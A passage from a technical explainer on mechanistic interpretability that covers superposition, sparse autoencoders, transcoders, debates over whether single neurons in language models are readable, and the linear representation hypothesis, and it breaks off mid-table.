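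The value of this arrangement therefore depends on how sparse the features are, meaning how rarely each one is active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others and always with strength 1, the squared error summed over the three features averages about 0.004. A layer that kept two perpendicular features and dropped the third would average 0.05. If each feature is active half the time, the average error is 0.56 with all three features and 0.50 with one dropped, so dropping a feature is better.

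The nonlinearity matters as much as the sparsity. Without the ReLU, the triangle gives two wrong readings of −0.5 for each of the three inputs in which exactly one feature is active. These readings add a squared error of 0.5 per input, or 1.5 in total, while dropping one feature adds only 1. With the ReLU, the triangle has no error on these inputs.

Elhage and colleagues observed the same trade-off in small networks that they trained to compress artificial features and recover them:

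$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

A network had two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they interfere positively by about 0.31, which a ReLU alone can't remove. A negative bias $b$ can push such small readings below zero. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a theory of the same model, distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but the network still drops some, from full representation, where it keeps them all.

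A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with $n$. The directions a network gives to features also depend on which features occur together. In the toy networks, features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

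### How a sparse autoencoder finds its units

If a network uses superposition, researchers need more units than it has neurons, and they don't know the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of unit activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

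Each unit has an encoder vector $w_i$, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The number of units $F$ is the dictionary size. For the triangle above, an SAE could use the three feature directions as both its encoder and decoder vectors. It would then turn (1, 0) into the unit activations 1, 0 and 0, and rebuild (1, 0) exactly.

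Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\right]$$

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active units, so most units stay at zero on any given input. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector long.

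The penalty also makes unit activations too small. Suppose one unit with a decoder vector of length one could rebuild an activation perfectly at strength 1. At strength $f$, the loss is $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the unit's activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Top-K SAEs avoid this penalty by keeping a fixed number of the largest unit activations and setting the rest to zero.

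In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 units were active on a token. About 65% of the units in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million working units.

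Training doesn't produce names for the units, so researchers have to label them. They usually collect the texts on which a unit is most active and have a language model describe what those texts share. A second model then uses the description to predict the unit's activation on other texts, and researchers score the description by the accuracy of these predictions.

Testing a unit's label on random texts can miss errors. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of texts would probably mention neither, so the test would not reveal that a label covering only Socrates was incomplete.

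### Transcoders

An SAE rebuilds the activations it reads, so its units describe a state without describing how the network computed it. A transcoder uses the same kind of units to imitate a computation. It reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Researchers can then trace a calculation through the transcoder's sparse units instead of the MLP's neurons. If $d_i$ is the output vector of a unit in one layer and $w_j$ is the input weight vector of a unit in a later layer, the dot product $w_j \cdot d_i$ measures the direct connection between them, ignoring normalisation. This number is the same for every input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs.

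Superposition makes these connections noisy, even if the units are correct. In the triangle, the connection from the first feature to a unit that reads the second is −0.5, although a link between them serves no purpose in the network. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained pairs of small networks from different random starting points. The useful connections matched across the two networks in a pair, but the interference did not. That comparison isn't practical for a large model. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, but suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than on one particular prompt.

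### Are learned features easier to interpret than neurons?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random units from the smallest SAE with 100 random MLP neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used it to predict activations on held-out text. On average, the SAE units were significantly more interpretable than the neurons. The units also weren't copies of neurons. For 82% of the units tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the unit's activation.

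This was important early evidence from a large commercial model, but the SAE read the residual stream and the neurons belonged to MLPs, so the units were not the only difference. Random sampling also gives a unit that is active on almost every text the same weight as one that is hardly ever active. Zhang and Wang measured each unit's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

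Across hundreds of SAEs, the units that supplied the largest average shares of the activation were less interpretable than the others and more likely to have near duplicates. In the median SAE, ten units supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, though the dictionaries contained 4,000 to 128,000 units. An average over random units can therefore make an SAE look more interpretable than it is in use.

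The best evidence from human judgement comes from image models. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) recruited 481 people for three online experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and analysed answers from the 392 who passed their checks. They selected 80 neurons from each network and matched each neuron with a learned direction. For each match, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and found ten directions in the layer's activations on those images. They found these directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of the SAE that allows no negative numbers, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

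In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or a learned direction, and nine contrasting images on the left. Two new images appeared between them, and the participant had to choose the one that shared a visual pattern with the images on the right. A participant who guessed would be right half the time. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions.

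The first experiment had a flaw. If all the images on the left showed monkeys, for example, a participant could reject a new image of a monkey without working out what the images on the right had in common. In the other two experiments, the images on the left therefore came from the same categories as those on the right.

| Experiment | Network | Neurons correct | Learned directions correct | Difference |
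|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| II, matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. In Experiment II, learned directions reduced the error rate from 23.8% to 14.9%. The directions also became easier to recognise in deeper layers of both networks, while neurons showed no reliable trend.

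Colin and colleagues measured interpretability only in the narrow sense of visual coherence, which is whether people can recognise a common pattern and find it in a new image. Participants did not have to name the pattern or predict what the network would do. In a separate check, ResNet50's outputs were about as sensitive to the learned directions as to the neurons, and VGG16's were slightly more sensitive to the learned directions, so the clearer patterns were relevant to the classification.

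ResNet50 and VGG16 were about equally interpretable when compared by neurons, but ResNet50 was more interpretable when compared by learned directions. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater superposition. This spread alone is weak evidence, because features may not align with individual neurons even without superposition.

The experiments have other limits. Colin and colleagues think matching the categories only partly solved the problem with the contrasting images. They also learned each set of directions from the images that most strongly activated one neuron, and selecting the most common pattern out of ten may have favoured clear patterns. They recommend repeating the test with a dictionary learned from the activations of a full layer.

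Even principal component analysis, a much simpler method, can improve on neurons. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations. For each neuron or component, 22 participants saw two visualisations, one in order and the other shuffled, and had to choose the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with principal components in every layer.

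Explaining 80% of the variance in AlexNet's first fully connected layer took 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Some gap is expected, because PCA chooses its directions to explain as much variance as possible. A more informative result is that, in most layers, removing the highest-variance components damaged accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. Dey and colleagues conclude that neurons are a poor basis for describing AlexNet. Their result is consistent with the 2017 rotation experiment, since neurons can be easier to interpret than random directions but harder than well-chosen ones. It isn't evidence for superposition, however, because PCA never finds more directions than the layer has dimensions.

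### Different dictionaries contain different units

SAE units often split when the dictionary gets larger. If SAEs recovered a network's own units, a larger dictionary would add the missing ones and leave the others unchanged. Templeton and colleagues found a "San Francisco" unit in their smallest SAE that corresponded to two units in the middle one and eleven more specific units in the largest. Larger dictionaries also added concepts, such as a group of units for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues as showing that no basic set of features stays the same across dictionary sizes.

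Whether a concept gets its own unit depends partly on how often it appears in the text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had roughly an even chance of getting one if its frequency was about one divided by the number of working units. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion working units to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Combinations of other units may represent the missing boroughs, much as "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City.

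Random starting weights can also affect which concepts a dictionary learns. If it has room for only two of three equally common and useful concepts, leaving out any one of them gives the same loss, so chance determines which one is missing. SAE training is also sensitive to its settings, which Colin and colleagues gave as one reason for choosing matrix factorisation instead.

Every dictionary also leaves out part of the activation. The SAEs of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers can test whether the missing part matters by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. This usually makes the model's predictions worse, so the SAE has lost something the model uses. The share of variance alone doesn't show how serious the loss is, because a network can rely on features that explain very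 little of the variance.

### Texts that fit the label but don't activate the unit

A unit's label describes the texts that activate it, but doesn't show which similar texts fail to activate it. The sparsity penalty can cause these failures. Suppose an SAE must represent an activation of (1, 1), where the first coordinate means that the text is about mathematics and the second that it is about algebra. With one unit for each coordinate, both units have an activation of 1 and the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single algebra unit with the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The mathematics unit is then inactive on algebra texts, although its other examples still suggest the label "mathematics", a problem researchers call feature absorption.

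Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common such gaps are. For each unit, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the unit and had it write ten similar ones. The unit's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. This method avoids relying on a written label, which might be too broad.

Researchers examined a sparse autoencoder with about one million units, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among 1,347 units with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not obviously explain these failures. In a blinded check, human annotators judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate their unit to be indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

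Only 6% of the interpretable units were this unreliable. But Tian and colleagues had excluded 79% of the units sampled from SAEs of this size, because they were too rare or often failed to respond to shortened versions of their examples. The result covers only common units that respond to short passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million units compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. If a unit labelled "harmful requests" doesn't activate, a researcher can't conclude that the request is harmless.

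### Labels that don't predict a unit's effect

A label based on a unit's top examples may describe what activates the unit but not how the unit affects the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by adding a unit's decoder direction to the residual stream at different strengths. They had labelled one unit "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model generated statements that it was an AI.

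Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the direction at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to zero. At 500, the model often dropped the disclaimer and spoke like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Both strengths are large relative to the stream vectors, which had an average length of about 1,577 on the test prompts. Subtracting the direction of a similar unit in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result. This removed the disclaimer, as the unit's label would suggest, without making the model less coherent, but the model also began to speak as "we".

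The study doesn't show how common such switches are. A screen of 50 units in Qwen found no other coherent example, because steering strong enough to change the style also degraded the text. The two researchers cite larger studies with similar results, including one by Arad and colleagues in which units rarely scored well both at describing the input and at changing the output.

Units can also have a joint effect that none of their labels suggests. Three units in Qwen had labels about philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing all three turned a recipe for tomato soup into placeholder text, although suppressing any one of them at the same strength left the recipe intact. The researchers' detector flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they distorted the stream by the same amount in random directions.

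### Useful without being unique

These problems matter less when researchers use a dictionary to find things than when they treat it as a complete list of the network's parts. Tian and colleagues mention several uses of the first kind, such as finding unexpected information in a model's activations and exploring training data. A unit can suggest a hypothesis that researchers then test in other ways, so it can be useful even if another SAE doesn't contain it.

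Templeton and colleagues found a learned feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python. It was also active on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. Forcing its activation to a high value on correct code made the model predict an error message, and forcing it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. These tests are evidence that the model represents errors in code, even if a larger dictionary would split the feature into several for different kinds of error.

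A readable unit alone would not have been enough, since SAEs can also find plausible features in networks with random weights. The reply also doesn't support claims that something is absent, because Claude knew some London boroughs for which researchers found no unit.

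## Are single neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalled two results from 2023 that helped turn researchers away from neurons. In an Anthropic study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The other was the 1.7% figure for GPT-2, from a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes most neurons in current models have one main job.

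Several other researchers returned to neurons in 2026. Unlike learned features, neurons need no extra training and leave no part of the activation unexplained. But the new studies measure different things, and some of their more striking figures depend on what the studies leave out.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

The neurons in the older MLP design have one vector of input weights each. Newer models such as OLMo, Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which have two. In the common SwiGLU version, neuron $i$ has a gate vector $g_i$, an up-projection vector $u_i$ and an output vector $w_i$:

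$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero, so the gate acts as a switch and the up-projection sets the activation's sign. If the gate's dot product is 2 and the up-projection's is 3, the activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.3. Changing the up-projection's dot product to −3 makes the activation −5.3. If the gate's dot product is −4, SiLU turns it into −0.07, and the neuron contributes little whether the up-projection's dot product is 3 or −3.

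As in the older design, a neuron may activate in very different contexts, but it always writes to the residual stream along the same direction, $w_i$.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by these contexts, because they have nothing obvious in common. An automated description of when it is active doesn't mention the name. The sign also matters, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative, so the neuron adds $-w$ rather than $w$.

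Shone and Dunlap used this approach to answer three common objections to interpreting single neurons. They translated output vectors into words with a lens, then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once, which counts against the objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A neuron's output was also found to keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. This counts against a second objection, that layers represent the same concept differently, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. A third objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. It does usually take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

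The 1% figure is about what neurons add, while researchers in 2023 were troubled by how little a neuron's activation reveals about the text. The "John" neuron is clear by the first standard because it adds a single concept, but its activation doesn't show whether the text is about hacking or the Bible. The example also comes from near the end of a 32-layer model, where it is natural for a neuron to add the next word.

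A neuron can also strengthen or remove information that is already in the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. The median cosine similarity was positive in early layers and negative in the last ones, so early neurons tend to strengthen the direction they detect and late neurons tend to remove it. A researcher who translates a late neuron's output vector as "Paris" therefore also has to check the sign of the neuron's activation, because the neuron may be removing "Paris" from the stream.

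### How many neurons does a computation need?

Even if each neuron is clear, a computation that involves most of the neurons in a model would be impossible to follow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B involves that many. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The study used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

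They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the gap between the logits of the two verbs, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. If $m$ is the average gap, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the gap is 3 for the full model, 0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.75 for the chosen one, faithfulness is 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. The same formula applied to the model without the circuit gives a score called completeness, which should be close to zero. A high score there would mean that other neurons can do the job too.

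About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, and about 100 were enough to control the model's choice. Neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of SAE units. A neuron at two token positions counts twice, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

Earlier studies found neurons much worse than SAEs partly because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output as their baseline. The output matrix has already mixed the neurons together by that point, and the coordinates follow the residual stream's arbitrary axes. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the output matrix instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

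A better method of ranking neurons, RelP, closed the remaining gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs, and it can be noisy in deep models. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the SiLU's switching factor as constants for the current input, then multiplies each neuron's change in activation by the gradient in this simplified model. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. RelP only determined which neurons to keep, and all the final tests ran on the original model.

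Arora and colleagues made the comparison fairer to SAEs by letting the SAE circuits include the reconstruction error as an extra unit. The two methods still use slightly different parts of the model, because the SAEs were applied to the MLP's output and the neurons come just before it. More importantly, a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. For a two-step geography question, automatic tracing returned 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand.

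In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero in each forward pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%.

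Loss is an average, so it can rise only slightly even when particular abilities are badly damaged. Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, where the gate and the up-projection are both negative. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so these activations are usually weak, and a rule that keeps only the strongest activations tends to discard them.

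The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out another omission. Goodfire had left the model's shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With the shared expert counted, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The same post reports how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the 2.9% limit. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

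| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, which suggests that neurons in larger models are more selective. But explaining everything a larger model does on a single token still requires reading more neurons, and 286,000 is far too many to read by hand. Arora and colleagues needed so few because they asked about only one choice between two verbs.

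Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the tokens. Inneratom-ai had not yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

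### Can a description predict a neuron's activation?

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. They traced which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and how later neurons use the output, then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

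AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test because random text seldom includes near misses that would show a description is too broad, or cases that would show it is too narrow, as with the SAE label for Socrates.

The simulation test was harder. The model had to predict the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers replaced the real activations with these predictions. The predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Agents could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. This is good evidence for the descriptions, because a vague summary of existing examples would be unlikely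 to lead to stronger activations than those examples produced.

The simulation applies to strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd. They argue that neurons have most of their influence in these ranges. The descriptions may still be useless for weaker activations, and small contributions from many neurons can add up to a large one.

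A neuron can score high on an automatic interpretability test and still respond to more than one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into smaller units, shows three neurons from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M. One scored 0.93 on such a test, although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, which scored 0.79, responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. The method split each of the three into 19 to 24 subunits, and those the researchers examined responded to more specific patterns, such as sports scores or cell biology. Three neurons from a very small model don't show how common such mixtures are, but they do show that a readable description of a neuron can be incomplete.

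The choice of texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a theory of neurons should be judged by its predictions in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected behaviour was a major reason this research began. The post suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that is active only on names in ordinary text might do something else on a jailbreak. Researchers had already found in 2021 that explanations of neurons could change with the dataset.

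### Were the classic examples misread?

In an essay presented as an informal working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that neurons are readable, and also that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons that first made researchers lose confidence in reading them.

The most famous evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. If so, the network isn't using them to store the car feature. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit that spreads a feature across unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

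InceptionV1's last layer was also full of neurons that seemed to be arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. After architectural changes that helped deep layers learn, with model size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is a strong argument against a simple version of the superposition hypothesis. If the mixtures had arisen because the network had too few neurons, changing the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have removed them.

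Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed cars with something unrelated. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, had no related features to merge, so they could only drop or overlap features.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the finished neuron might think the first and last patterns were unrelated.

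In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Around 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Counting poles makes sense for SwiGLU neurons, because their positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions. It also raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with a different job for each sign counts as two poles with one job each.

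### What changed since 2023?

The older and newer figures look like a dramatic reversal, but they are on different scales.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Rating of a neuron's interpretability, out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons whose description captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Poles with one main job | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Telling activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |
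| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts | About 1% or fewer |

Weak activations explain part of the difference between 1.7% and 90%. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens that concern the Titanic, and an unpredictable 1 or −1 on all the others. The description "the Titanic" accounts for every strong activation but only half of the variance, because the small activations are so numerous. This neuron would fall just below the threshold under OpenAI's measure, while Cammarata would count it as having one main job.

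The real Titanic neuron activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata says that including such activations usually adds related things and seldom makes the neuron's purpose unclear. Cammarata also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold and on what counts as one thing. For strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures.

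The definition of a neuron's job has changed too. Cammarata found that supposedly unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron often came just before the word "boat", a connection missed by a tool that used only the preceding text. Judging neurons by their output or by the text that follows is reasonable, since a network's purpose is to produce an output. It also makes a single job easier to find, because many contexts can lead to the same word.

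Better tools account for some of the improvement. The clearest evidence is from Arora and colleagues, who kept the model and task fixed and found far smaller circuits by measuring before the output matrix and ranking neurons with RelP.

It's harder to tell how much the language models themselves have changed. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a model represent more features without losing sparsity, and that mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly. The InceptionV1 experiment supports the general idea that architecture matters, but InceptionV1 is an image model. A fair comparison would apply the same measure and threshold to both GPT-2 and Qwen3-32B.

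### Superposition in the neurons or in the stream?

Finding readable or polysemantic neurons doesn't settle whether a network uses superposition. Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't settle the question either.

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical model near full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. The stream is the bottleneck between layers, so it needs compression much more. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results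 from VPD, a method for splitting a model's weights into parts. The MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons, so unrelated features would not need to share neurons.

Anthropic's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found direct evidence of interference in the stream. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of only 256 dimensions, then calculated the connections between tokens, transcoder features and outputs. In a text containing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It probably exists because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

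This connection runs from a token directly through the residual stream to the output, so it doesn't show that neurons are polysemantic. The researchers do believe they are, which is why they used transcoder features. Their results also show that clear units aren't enough to make a model readable. Removing the least effective 70% of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the remaining helpful connections still outnumbered the original transformer's parameters.

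Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide evidence that neurons in one kind of ordinary MLP are not clean. They trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. In the main model, each layer had 8,192 neurons but kept only the eight strongest at any position. GPT-4o-mini described neurons from the examples that activated them most, then used the descriptions to distinguish examples that activated a neuron from those that didn't. Random guessing would be right half the time.

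| Model | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|
| Sparse, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.866 |
| Dense, 8,192 neurons per layer | 0.667 |
| Dense, 1,024 neurons per layer, same loss as the sparse model | 0.605 |

The active examples were chosen in proportion to their activation strength, so weak activations can't fully explain the dense models' low scores. A shortage of neurons can't fully explain them either, because the wide dense model had as many neurons as the sparse one. But these are tiny models without gates, and Cammarata's claims mainly concern much larger modern models.

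Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse neurons. The number alone is compatible with both views. If the 150 sparse neurons responded to different kinds of animal, the dense neuron would represent a broad concept of the sort Cammarata describes, but if they responded to unrelated topics, that would be strong evidence for superposition.

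One way to decide between the views is therefore to test whether topics that share a neuron are related. Raters could compare pairs of topics from the same neuron with pairs from different neurons, without knowing which were which. The pairs from different neurons are needed as a control because people can find a link between almost any two topics. Recursive generalization predicts that pairs from the same neuron will seem much more closely related than the control pairs. Superposition predicts little difference, but it also predicts that topics sharing a neuron will rarely occur together, since this limits interference.

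Another test would be to repeat the training from different random starting weights. If a network can pack unrelated features together in many equally good ways, the combinations should vary from run to run. If neurons instead start with one concept and expand to related ones, similar combinations should recur more often than by chance. Copies of the network saved throughout training would show whether the extra concepts developed from the original one.

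Researchers could also look for the kind of circuit that Cammarata says is missing, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that have other functions and a later neuron recovers it. They would need to intervene on the network to show that the later neuron depends on the combination. One convincing case in a large model would show that superposition occurs in its neurons, but not that it is common. To test the claim about how common it is, inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90% figure. The result will depend on whether the study includes weak activations and unusual texts, so reporting the share at several thresholds would be most informative.

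## When is a single direction too simple a description?

Probes, neurons and SAE units all describe an activation by how far it extends along some direction. This works well for a property that is either present or absent, or that varies in strength. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks themselves represent properties this way.

In its weak form, the hypothesis is that some features are directions. Much of the evidence so far supports this, including the feature for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet. The strong form is that all of them are. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the strong form into two claims. The first is that every representation in a large language model lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that a hidden state is a sum of a few of these:

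$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

They dispute only the first claim. The 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* criticises a version that also makes a claim about computation, namely that any mechanism in a network can be usefully broken down into directions with specific functions.

### Seven days on a circle

Days of the week are a simple case in which one direction isn't enough. Number them from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day $k$ at the point $(\cos(2\pi k/7), \sin(2\pi k/7))$:

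| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
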